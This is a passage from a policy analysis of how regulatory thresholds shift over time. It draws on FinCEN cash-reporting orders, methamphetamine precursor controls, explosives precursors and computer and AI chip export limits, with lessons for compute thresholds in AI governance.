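Esperanza Gomez Escobar, who runs a family business of this kind in San Diego, challenged the order in court. About 99% of the shop's monthly transactions were above the limit, and the complaint estimated that the reports would add 14 to 17 hours of work a day. She said she lost 50% to 60% of her customers in the one week the order applied to her. These are a litigant's figures, but a $200 limit would plainly cover most people cashing a paycheck.

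In July 2026, a divided federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld a decision that blocked enforcement of the order. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Blocks FinCEN's Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026) explains that the majority thought the order was probably a general rule, because it applied to every such business in an area with more than a million people, and that FinCEN should therefore have invited public comments first. The judges also found that FinCEN had probably failed to consider the cost to businesses, since its only evidence of that cost was a heavily redacted draft memo dated "March XX".

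FinCEN had already raised the limit fivefold, to $1,000, in September 2025, after a lower court temporarily blocked the first order. The stated aim was to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses", according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*, but the new order also covered entire counties instead of only selected ZIP codes. In March 2026, FinCEN added three counties in New Mexico and two more in Arizona, including Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. In the March announcement, FinCEN predicted new leads and prosecutions but did not say how many the earlier orders had produced.

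The version of FinCEN's geographic targeting order in force from September 3, 2026, to March 1, 2027, lists only counties in Texas and New Mexico, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). California and Arizona are missing, probably because both are in the Ninth Circuit. FinCEN also encourages businesses to report transactions that appear to be split to stay below $1,000, so structuring is still a problem at the new threshold.

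The STREAMLINE Act would triple the national cash threshold but preserve the Treasury's power to set lower thresholds in particular areas, so the Treasury could still issue another such order.

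## How chemical controls moved from bulk sales to logs of retail purchases

Most of the lower payment thresholds that US authorities have adopted or proposed since 2020 have not lasted. Congress had more success with the ingredients of methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant. In 1988 it regulated bulk sales of these chemicals but exempted medicines that contained them. By late 2006, anyone buying more than one or two cold tablets with these ingredients had to show identification and sign a log.

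A precursor is a chemical used to make another substance, in this case an illegal drug. The main precursors of methamphetamine are ephedrine, used in some asthma medicines, and pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines. Like AI chips, they have many legitimate buyers and few manufacturers. The Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine* reports that only a handful of companies worldwide make them in bulk, because production takes expensive equipment and exact technique.

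### From bulk powder to cold tablets

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 made companies keep records of bulk sales of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine but exempted tablets and capsules. For ephedrine, the recordkeeping requirement began at 1 kilogram, the amount in about 48,800 tablets. Illegal laboratories responded by buying tablets by the million, according to *Removal of Exemption for Certain Pseudoephedrine Products* (1996), a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) rule.

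In 1993 Congress passed a second law, which from the following April ended the exemption for medicines with ephedrine as their only active ingredient and required distributors to register with the DEA. The 1-kilogram threshold still allowed too much ephedrine to be sold without controls, so the DEA abolished it in November 1994. Pseudoephedrine medicines stayed exempt because few methamphetamine laboratories were using them. In 1995, however, the DEA found that at least 28% of the 327 laboratories it helped to seize had used pseudoephedrine. One customer at a chain pharmacy asked for 300 tablets, worked up to 10,000 and then ordered 50,000.

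The DEA's 1996 rule extended the controls to pseudoephedrine tablets but tried to exempt ordinary shoppers. Shops would have to keep records only of single sales of at least 48 grams, or about 976 standard tablets, an eight-month supply at the maximum dose. Some commenters feared that shops would have to put the tablets behind the counter and record every sale. The DEA replied that these commenters had "misread the proposal" and that personal purchases would require neither, but federal law required both ten years later.

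Congress passed a stricter law in October 1996, four days before the DEA's rule was due to take effect. It set the retail threshold for pseudoephedrine at 24 grams but exempted small blister packs, presumably because emptying hundreds of them takes time. A 2000 law kept this exemption but cut the threshold to 9 grams, or 183 tablets, because laboratories were getting supplies from shops and mail-order sellers. In *Implementation of the Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996* (2002), the DEA predicted that as controls on wholesalers improved, "the pressure to divert from retail sources will increase".

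These retail thresholds determined when a shop had to register and keep records. In practice they worked as sales limits, because hardly any shop wanted the paperwork. Only two retailers in the country had registered, according to the DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006). But customers could still get around the limits by buying blister packs or visiting several shops. In 2004, police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents, a record at the time, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013).

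The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, signed in March 2006, extended the rules to nearly every retail sale. A shop may sell one customer at most 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine (73 tablets) a day, and a customer may buy at most 9 grams in 30 days. Shops must keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. They must check photo identification, log each buyer's name, address and signature with the product, quantity and time of sale, and keep the log for two years. Only sales of single packages with no more than 60 milligrams are exempt from the log.

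An adult taking the maximum dose every day would use 120 tablets in 30 days, under the limit of 183. A parent buying for a whole family might reach the limit, but most patients would not, so the main change for them was that the shop now recorded who they were.

| Measure | What it controlled | Source of supply that prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 act | Bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine | Bulk chemicals |
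| 1993 act | Medicines with only ephedrine; no minimum after November 1994 | Ephedrine tablets |
| 1996 act | Retail pseudoephedrine sales from 24 grams, except blister packs | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| 2000 act | Retail threshold cut to 9 grams, except blister packs | Shops and mail-order sellers |
| 2005 act | Nearly all retail sales, with daily and 30-day limits | Blister packs and repeated small purchases |

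The wholesale threshold lasted until 2010, longer than the retail one. Before then, distributors could sell less than 1 kilogram of pseudoephedrine without triggering the DEA's reporting and recordkeeping rules. *Removal of Thresholds for the List I Chemicals Pseudoephedrine and Phenylpropanolamine* (2010) ended this exemption and removed the thresholds for imports and exports. The DEA reasoned that unregulated distribution of any amount made diversion to illegal laboratories more likely, according to The Tan Sheet's *PSE reporting threshold erased* (2010).

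### Checking purchases across pharmacies

The daily limit applies to the shop, but the DEA's *CMEA General Information* explains that it is illegal for a buyer to knowingly purchase more than 9 grams in 30 days. A pharmacist with a paper log could not tell whether a customer had already bought the maximum elsewhere.

States therefore began to link the logs electronically. The main system is the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx). A pharmacy enters the customer's details before completing a sale, and NPLEx adds the purchase to the customer's earlier ones at all participating pharmacies, including those in other states. If the total would exceed a legal limit, the clerk gets a message to refuse the sale. GAO found that 17 states were using NPLEx by December 2012. The manufacturers of pseudoephedrine medicines paid for the system, which let them keep selling their products without a prescription.

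In 2011, pharmacies in 11 states made 15.5 million sales through the system, which blocked about 435,000 more, or 2.7% of all attempted purchases. Some of the blocked customers had probably lost track of how much they had bought, and others were too young to buy the medicine, so not all of them were supplying a laboratory.

The system also made the logs much more useful to the police, who no longer had to visit each shop to read them. They could search for a person online or have the system email them whenever that person bought pseudoephedrine. A Tennessee task force set an alert for a suspect and found that he had sold his purchase to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi.

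Officials in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that suspects became harder to identify once the system blocked purchases over the limit. Under earlier systems that only recorded purchases, a buyer who exceeded the limit gave the police a reason to investigate and sometimes grounds for a search warrant.

The main way around the system was "smurfing", in which an organizer recruited people to buy the legal maximum at different shops and then combined their purchases. According to GAO, recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly, and a box that cost $7 or less could be resold for $30 to $100.

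Some groups also used false identification. In 2012, police in Tennessee found that at least eight people had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases. Under the federal limit, eight people could have bought 648 grams in that time using their own names, so the false IDs gained the group little extra pseudoephedrine but kept its members' names out of the log.

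### Effects on domestic laboratories

Laboratory incidents fell by about 70%, from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007. These figures include abandoned equipment and dumpsites as well as working laboratories. Officials credited the decline mainly to the sales restrictions. The federal act explains only part of it, because Oklahoma had passed a similar law in 2004 and more than 30 other states had followed by November 2005.

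In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used the different timing of these state laws to estimate that they reduced the number of laboratories operating in a state by 36%. This is about half the national fall, but it is more informative because comparing states can separate the effect of a state's law from nationwide changes.

The number of incidents rose again, to more than 15,000 by 2010. GAO reports that officials blamed smurfing and a new production method that let people make small batches quickly with less pseudoephedrine.

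The two causes reinforced each other, because a smaller batch needs fewer buyers. In its 2002 rule, the DEA estimated that illegal laboratories turned 50% to 70% of their pseudoephedrine, by weight, into methamphetamine. GAO counts a laboratory as small if it produces less than 56 grams. The number of people who would have to buy their full 30-day allowance is

grams of methamphetamine / (yield x 9 grams)

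Making 56 grams would take the allowances of 9 to 13 people. A "super lab", which can make about 4,500 grams in a day, would need the allowances of roughly 720 to 1,000 people for each day's output. Some organizers did supply super labs in California by buying from large groups of smurfs, but recruiting that many people is much harder. Of the laboratories that police seized from 2008 through 2011 and recorded a capacity for, more than 87% were small.

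Electronic tracking did not reverse the trend. In Kentucky, which introduced it in June 2008, incidents rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. Incidents were also far higher by 2011 in Oklahoma and Tennessee, which had started tracking in 2006. Because incidents were rising nationally too, it is unclear from these figures whether tracking had no effect or slowed the increase.

#### Prescription-only rules

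Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi did so in July 2010. In Mississippi, laboratory incidents fell by 66% from their peak to about 321 in 2011. Sales of pseudoephedrine products, including prescriptions but excluding Walmart's sales, fell from about 749,000 in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the lost sales would have gone to laboratories, but some ordinary customers probably also went without the drug rather than contact a doctor about a stuffy nose.

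Incidents also fell in neighboring states, which complicates the comparison. From 2005 to 2011, they fell by 76% in California and 94% in Washington, though neither state required a prescription. From 2009 to 2011, they fell by more than half in Arkansas and Louisiana. For much of 2011, the DEA also had no money left to clean up laboratories, so local police had less reason to report the ones they found.

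GAO tried to control for such differences with a statistical model that compared Oregon with other states and included factors such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. GAO estimated that the prescription rule was associated with a fall of more than 90% in the rate of laboratory incidents. Two studies published in 2012 had found no such effect, which GAO attributed to their methods and to when their data had been downloaded. The rule probably reduced the number of laboratories in Oregon, but the size of the effect is less certain than GAO's figure implies.

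People could also cross a state line to buy. From mid-October 2011 through August 2012, buyers using Oregon identification made more than 30,000 purchases in neighboring states. Buyers using Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 such purchases over a period that varied by state. Some of these buyers only wanted to treat a cold. Arkansas and Alabama responded with laws that in effect required Mississippi residents to have a prescription there too.

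### Effects on the drug supply

Methamphetamine remained widely available in Oregon after the state's own laboratories had almost disappeared. The Congressional Research Service reports that Mexican trafficking organizations quickly supplied the markets that small US laboratories had served, and with a purer drug. GAO cites a DEA estimate that these organizations made about 80% of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States. Many of their laboratories were in Mexico, where US retail limits did not apply.

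Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker tested whether Mississippi's prescription rule reduced the supply of methamphetamine by looking at its price, which should rise when the drug becomes scarce. They compared the state with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted combination of other states chosen to resemble it before the rule. They found no evidence that the rule changed prices, and concluded that such rules can reduce the number of small laboratories without much effect on drug use, because production may move elsewhere.

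Cutting off large suppliers had a much bigger effect. In May 1995, the DEA shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the precursors for US methamphetamine. The 1993 act made this easier by letting the agency revoke a company's registration without proving criminal intent. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that after the shutdown, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

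The shutdown is a likely cause of the changes because they were so sudden. But the price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, even while the drug was scarce.

The effects of Mexico's controls may have lasted longer. Traffickers had used Canada as a source until it began regulating precursors in 2003, then shifted production to Mexico. In March 2007, the Mexican government closed a chemical company. A study reported in Research & Development World found that the number of people in the United States who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35%, or about half a million, after the closure. The number generally stayed below its earlier level through 2014, with a possible partial recovery in 2013.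 The US retail limits had taken full effect only six months before the closure, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the decrease.

Producers could also change their starting material. In the 1960s and 1970s, motorcycle gangs had made methamphetamine from a different chemical, called P2P, which typically yields a drug about half as potent. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, examines the emergence of less potent types associated with P2P after Mexico restricted ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. The Congressional Research Service had written that producers could not readily make methamphetamine without those two chemicals. Controlling an ingredient works only as long as producers cannot readily make the drug without it.

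Tighter rules can also change who runs the trade. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* examined the Czech Republic, where production was mostly small-scale, and found that organized crime became more involved after the government restricted precursors. It found no clear improvement in arrests or nonfatal poisonings.

The retail limits still had some value because small laboratories cause fires and leave toxic waste. US police reported that these laboratories affected more than 21,000 children from 2002 through 2011. Reducing the number of laboratories prevents some of this harm even if people use as much methamphetamine as before.

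### Explosives precursors

Ingredients for homemade explosives pose a similar problem because many have ordinary uses. People bleach hair with hydrogen peroxide and fertilize fields with ammonium nitrate. In 2013, the European Union restricted sales to the public of several such chemicals above set concentrations. National governments could ban the stronger products or license buyers. For some chemicals, they could instead let anyone buy the stronger products if the seller recorded the purchase.

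In 2019, a new EU regulation stopped governments from relying on a purchase record, so they had to choose between a ban and a license. It also restricted more chemicals and required sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Oregon and Mississippi had made a similar change when they replaced purchase limits with prescriptions.

The concentration thresholds exempt most household products. They are also harder to evade by splitting purchases than a quantity limit is, because ten bottles of a weak solution are no more concentrated than one.

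The United States tried to control retail sales of ammonium nitrate, which Timothy McVeigh had used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. A 2007 law required the Department of Homeland Security to make buyers and sellers register. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but never finalized it.

Part of the reason may be how Congress wrote the two laws. The methamphetamine act itself set the sales limits and described the log, so the daily limit took effect within a month of the president's signature. The ammonium nitrate law instead depended on an agency to design and run a new registration system. Extending monitoring to small purchases therefore required both fear of misuse and someone to make the system work.

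### What carries over to compute

After Congress controlled bulk sales of methamphetamine precursors, buyers got around the controls by making small purchases. Compute rules could be evaded in the same way. Under the November 2026 rule on rented chips, a customer could try to rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated data centers, and detecting this would require a shared database like NPLEx. The database would have to include many customers who never came near the limit, just as NPLEx recorded millions of ordinary purchases to block a few.

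The new production method made small purchases of pseudoephedrine more useful, much as better algorithms let developers do more with a small cluster. But a gram of pseudoephedrine can never yield more than a gram of methamphetamine, and nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much capability developers can get from a given amount of compute.

Splitting purchases is less useful for training a model than for making a drug. A drug maker can combine tablets bought by ten shoppers and lose nothing, but it is hard to train a large model on chips spread across ten buildings.

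A methamphetamine laboratory uses up its pseudoephedrine with every batch and has to buy more, so officials get repeated chances to identify it from pharmacy logs. Cloud companies' records offer similar chances, because customers who rent chips have to keep renting them. But a buyer can use chips for years after a single purchase, so there may be no later purchase for officials to notice, although a registry may help them find the chips.

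The comparison with chemicals is weakest for open-weight models, because people can copy them, and running them doesn't use them up. A log of downloads would miss anyone who got a copy from someone else.

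## Computer export controls: limits that rose for decades and then tightened

US export controls on computers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold. They loosened for decades, while US drug laws expanded to cover smaller and smaller purchases of chemicals. An exporter needed a license to send a computer to certain countries if the machine was faster than a set limit, and between 1992 and 2002 the government raised that limit nearly a thousandfold. In 2022 the government set new limits on AI chips, which it tightened a year later and partly relaxed in 2026.

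### How far the limit rose

The government measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In January 1996 it began sorting countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license, while exports of fast computers to tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya were practically impossible. Most of the argument was over tier 3, which had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the speed above which a computer needed a license for export to tier 3. The first two limits predate the tiers.

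| Date of change | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Most of these values appear in McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. A chapter of a Commerce Department report, *High Performance Computers*, confirms the two limits that applied just before August 2000. From 1994 to 2002, the limit for civilian buyers doubled about every 14 months on average.

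### Why officials kept raising it

Ordinary computers kept exceeding the limit. In 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Under the 1996 limits, an exporter would have needed a license to send any of them to a military buyer in China, and many of them to a civilian one. In 2000, officials raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS, which they called a "realistic and enforceable control level" because computers up to that speed were widely available (Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000)). Officials based the 190,000 MTOPS limit on a type of server, with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, that they expected to be common by early 2002.

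Buyers could also link small machines to match a large one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force. The limit applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could assemble such a cluster without a license. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

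But a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A Defense Department analysis concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance computer. So the limit on single machines still denied buyers something useful, even though clusters were a partial substitute.

Officials also argued that foreign companies would sell whatever American ones could not. This argument was weak in the 1990s. In 1998, GAO found little foreign competition, and US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in tier 3 countries. The argument was stronger by 2006, when Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

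Industry pressure helps explain why the limit sometimes rose before it had to. The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The President's report to Congress then named ten companies as makers of the 32-processor server. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was producing one, and several of the others had no plans to. Demand was also small. In 2001, the Commerce Department received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. These computers were not yet mass-market goods, although their processors soon would be.

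When one country raised its limit, others came under pressure to do the same. The United States coordinated its limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (33 at the time) that agreed on which civilian goods with military uses to control. In January 2002, the United States raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members stayed at 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage. The group agreed to the higher limit that December.

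### The checks Congress added

The 1996 policy left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, a judgment GAO considered especially difficult in China. Russia reportedly evaded the license requirement to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a license.

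In November 1997, Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 to require exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Officials also had to check on each such computer after delivery.

The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level but had to send Congress a justification and wait six months, a period Congress later cut to 60 days. The justification had to cover whether foreign companies sold computers of the speeds in question, what military uses those computers had, and how such uses would affect US security.

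These requirements slowed the increases but did not stop them. Just over four years after the law passed, the license limit for civilian buyers had risen from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and the level for advance notice had also risen.

Checks after delivery were hard to carry out because the Chinese government decided when US officials could visit. By January 2002, about 700 checks were outstanding. Some were for computers that had been above an earlier, lower limit but were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

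### What the increases gave up

In 2000, GAO objected that the President's justifications covered only some military uses and did not explain how those uses would affect US security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found similar gaps in his case for the 85,000 MTOPS limit.

Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS on the market and what they thought they could control, rather than on what people could do with the computers. Yet computers at or below that speed could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. A 2001 study by the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency had concluded that computers with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapons designers.

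A computer can still have military uses after it becomes common. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the much-cited example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004, an ordinary desktop was at least six times as fast.

The State Department conceded some of the shortcomings but replied that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively. In 2006 the Defense Department added that the number and variety of military uses made a complete list impractical. Both replies have some force, because an unenforceable limit provides no protection. But they justify raising the limit only if the government does so openly and knows what harm to expect, and it never properly estimated that harm.

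A weapons program also needed more than hardware. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes data from real tests, which few countries have and all of them guard closely. Exporting faster computers to most countries was therefore less dangerous. The risk was greater with Russia and China, which had tested nuclear weapons and knew how to use powerful computers.

### A new measure in 2006

By 2006, the government had also abandoned MTOPS. The formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at, so it could overstate their scientific capability by up to a factor of two. It also treated a collection of ordinary processors much like a vector supercomputer, a specialized machine that applies one instruction to many numbers at once and was more valuable for military work.

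Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance:

adjusted peak performance = trillions of 64-bit operations per second x weight

The unit was the weighted teraflop (WT), with a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for other processors. The new limit of 0.75 WT allowed 2.5 trillion operations per second on other processors but only about 0.83 trillion on vector ones. An Itanium processor that the bureau expected by the end of 2007 would score 0.0384 WT, so a computer could contain 19 of them and stay within the limit.

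The change of measure also raised the limit. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of them would no longer need a license. GAO again judged the security analysis inadequate, but Commerce and Defense disputed that judgment. The government announced another increase in the limit in 2011.

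In explaining the 2006 rule, the bureau said that fast-improving technology had led many people with personal computers to ask whether export controls applied to them. It expected the new limit to reduce the burden on these owners.

But the same rule kept a far lower limit for some destinations. Separate anti-terrorism controls had started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 processor. The bureau converted this limit to 0.00001 WT, which nearly any working computer would have exceeded by then. Officials were willing to control mass-market goods when the buyers were in a few hostile countries, where American companies probably had few sales to lose.

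### New limits on AI chips

The bureau returned to tighter controls in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It argued that China could use the chips to train AI models that would improve weapons and surveillance. The first limits were based on both a chip's speed and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just under these limits, mainly by slowing the connections between chips.

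In October 2023, the bureau rewrote the limits around total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure introduced earlier, and performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area. Splitting a large chip into two smaller ones halves the TPP of each but leaves the density unchanged, so a density limit makes it harder to get around a TPP limit by selling more, smaller chips. Slowing a chip's connections no longer kept it under the limits, because the new limits did not depend on connection speed.

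The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement for these chips well beyond China and Macau, and to companies with headquarters or parents in the most restricted countries. After complaints that the 2022 rule was too complex and had come without enough warning, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) simplified the calculations. But it defended the short notice, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

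#### The partial relaxation in January 2026

Until January 2026, the bureau presumed it would refuse applications to send these chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

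Exporters still needed a license. To get one, they had to show that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the company had shipped to users in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

The relaxed rule also required more information about who would use the chips. The buyer had to screen its customers for unauthorized remote access. The exporter had to list any remote users located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company was based in one of them. While refusal was nearly certain, the bureau had little need to know who would use the chips. Loosening a limit can therefore lead to closer monitoring if the government allows sales to buyers it still distrusts.

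The new policy applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia still faced a presumption of refusal. Ten months later, the bureau's rule on rented chips closed off another foreign route.

### Why the limits moved both ways

In the 1990s, many companies made the parts for fast computers, and the same processors went into office machines, so controlling them would have meant licensing a large share of ordinary trade. AI chips come from far fewer suppliers and go mainly to data centers, so the bureau could set a strict limit in 2022 without affecting most computer sales. When Nvidia designed chips that fell outside that limit, the bureau could cover them by changing what it measured. In 2000, it had no comparable way to stop people from linking ordinary computers together.

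The 2026 relaxation seems to have had a different aim, to keep China behind the United States rather than below a fixed level of computing power. The limit of 21,000 TPP, which falls between the H200 and Nvidia's newer B200, fits that aim when combined with the cap on China's share. Such a limit can rise whenever a better chip comes out, much like a training threshold that follows the frontier.

Commercial interests also favored looser limits in both periods, as the computer makers' letter shows for 2002. But the AI chip rules were easier to change in either direction. The bureau put the 2022 limits into force before considering public comments and issued the 2026 change as a final rule on the day it took effect. Raising the old computer limit required a report to Congress, though GAO's findings suggest this was a weak barrier.

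The computer limits are the most encouraging precedent so far for the claim that monitoring can stay confined. As mass-market machines approached the threshold, officials raised it instead of tracking everyone who bought one. But the limits applied only to exports to some countries. An American could own a computer of any speed without telling the government, so officials never had to decide whether to monitor domestic users. The companies that wanted higher limits were also few, well organized and losing potential sales. People who object to domestic monitoring are more numerous but may be harder to organize.

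Raising the limit also let foreign militaries have faster computers. The US government could accept that because it kept better ones for itself and because a weapons program needed much more than a computer. Raising the limit would be harder to accept if the danger were an AI model running on an ordinary desktop, which the higher limit would not cover.

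## What makes a threshold fall, hold or rise

The limit on computer exports rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, while the limit on sales of cold tablets fell until it covered almost every purchase. Buyers had got around both limits by combining small quantities, so evasion alone doesn't explain the difference. It also depended on how much it cost to monitor smaller amounts and who had to pay.

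### How one rule can lead to the next

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might favor makes it materially more likely that other people will later adopt one you oppose. A sensible line between the two decisions rules this out only if later voters, legislators and judges will draw it in the same place.

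A first step can make the next one cheaper. In Volokh's example, a city is considering street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras that can't recognize faces and whose tapes the police soon erase, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. Three in ten of the people who like some kind of camera think the equipment costs too much. A proposal for the full system would therefore fail, with

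60% x 0.7 = 42% of the vote,

but the limited system would pass, with

(20% + 60%) x 0.7 = 56%.

Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and 60% of voters support adding face recognition and archives. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the people who wanted only limited cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

The Treasury's 2026 order to money transmitters in Minnesota fits this mechanism well. Officials could easily demand reports on transfers of $3,000 or more because a 1995 rule already required the businesses to keep those records. Volokh adds that information can lower legal barriers. Searching every home for guns would be unconstitutional in the United States, but a gun registry might give police probable cause to search the homes of registered owners. A chip registry might similarly give inspectors grounds to search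 a particular building.

Weak enforcement can build support for a stricter law. Some people would rather have no law at all but dislike seeing one ignored, so once it exists they vote to enforce it harshly. The history of methamphetamine controls looks similar. Each control on the ingredients left a gap, which laboratories used and the government then closed. A limit on training runs could lead to the same response, since a developer can evade a rule aimed at large clusters by running a small cluster for longer.

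An existing law may also change what people consider acceptable. In 1979, the Supreme Court approved tracking the phone numbers a person had dialed. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, Volokh notes, most people on both sides took the earlier decision for granted and argued about how closely web addresses resembled phone numbers. This effect may so far have helped keep the compute threshold from changing. California and New York both use the 10^26 FLOP threshold from the 2023 federal order, although President Trump revoked that order. A legislator who wants a lower threshold has to explain why it should differ.

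A rule can also reduce the number of people who would oppose a stricter one later. If an expensive safety course puts people off buying handguns, fewer voters will own one in later years, and a ban will be easier to pass. Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers toward renting AI chips rather than owning them could likewise leave fewer owners to object to the next restriction.

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another law article on slippery slopes, claims that one step makes the next more likely, not inevitable, and Volokh acknowledges that some mechanisms make the next step less likely. After the fight over the $600 threshold for payment platforms, Congress restored the old threshold and raised a related one for contractors. Volokh focuses on legislatures and courts, but agencies set several of the compute thresholds. An agency doesn't have to win over swing voters, so it can take advantage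 of lower costs more directly.

### When old records get a new use

Monitoring can expand while the threshold stays the same. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore disputable, change in a data-processing system's proper role. Each step looks like ordinary change, in which a system does more of the same job, but the job itself changes.

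Cutting the limit on rented chips from 760 H100s to 400 would be an ordinary change that anyone could see and debate. If officials instead began using the same customer records to investigate unrelated crimes, the limit would stay the same. The Minnesota order comes close to this, because investigators had previously requested records one case at a time and now receive regular reports. However, the Treasury announced the order openly, so people could notice the change.

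An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep should be expected rather than treated as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. That is a reason to judge a compute rule by the records it creates as well as by its threshold.

### Comparing the cases

| Case and result | What got past the limit | What prompted the change | One more record | Who bore the burden | Indexed? | Who could change the number |
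|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment platforms: cut to $600 in 2021, never applied, reversed in 2025 | Untaxed income from small sales | Pandemic relief law | A yearly tax form | Millions of small sellers | No | Congress, though the tax agency delayed it |
| Cash reports: $10,000 since 1972, down 86% in real value by 2023 | Deposits split into smaller ones | Inflation | A report by a bank | Banks and their customers | No | Treasury or Congress |
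| Border cash order: cut to $200 in 2025, raised to $1,000 that year | Suspected cartel money | Campaign against cartels | A report on most customers | Small money services shops | No, but each order expires | Treasury |
| International transfers: cut to $250 proposed in 2020, withdrawn in 2026 | Small transfers linked to terrorism and drugs | Review of suspicious transactions | One sender's details | Banks, crypto companies and their customers | No | Treasury and Federal Reserve |
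| Methamphetamine ingredients: cut repeatedly from 1988 to 2006 | Tablets, then small packs | Illegal laboratories | An ID check and a log entry | Pharmacies and people with colds | No | Mostly Congress |
| Computer exports: raised nearly a thousandfold, 1992–2002 | Clusters of ordinary machines | Faster processors | A license application or advance notice | A few manufacturers | No, but revised often | President, after reporting to Congress |
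| AI chip exports: tightened in 2023, partly relaxed in 2026 | Chips designed to fall just under the limit | Nvidia's redesigned chips | A license application | A few chip companies and their foreign buyers | No | Bureau of Industry and Security |

Evasion occurred in every case, including the one where officials kept raising the threshold. Evasion creates pressure to change a threshold but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls.

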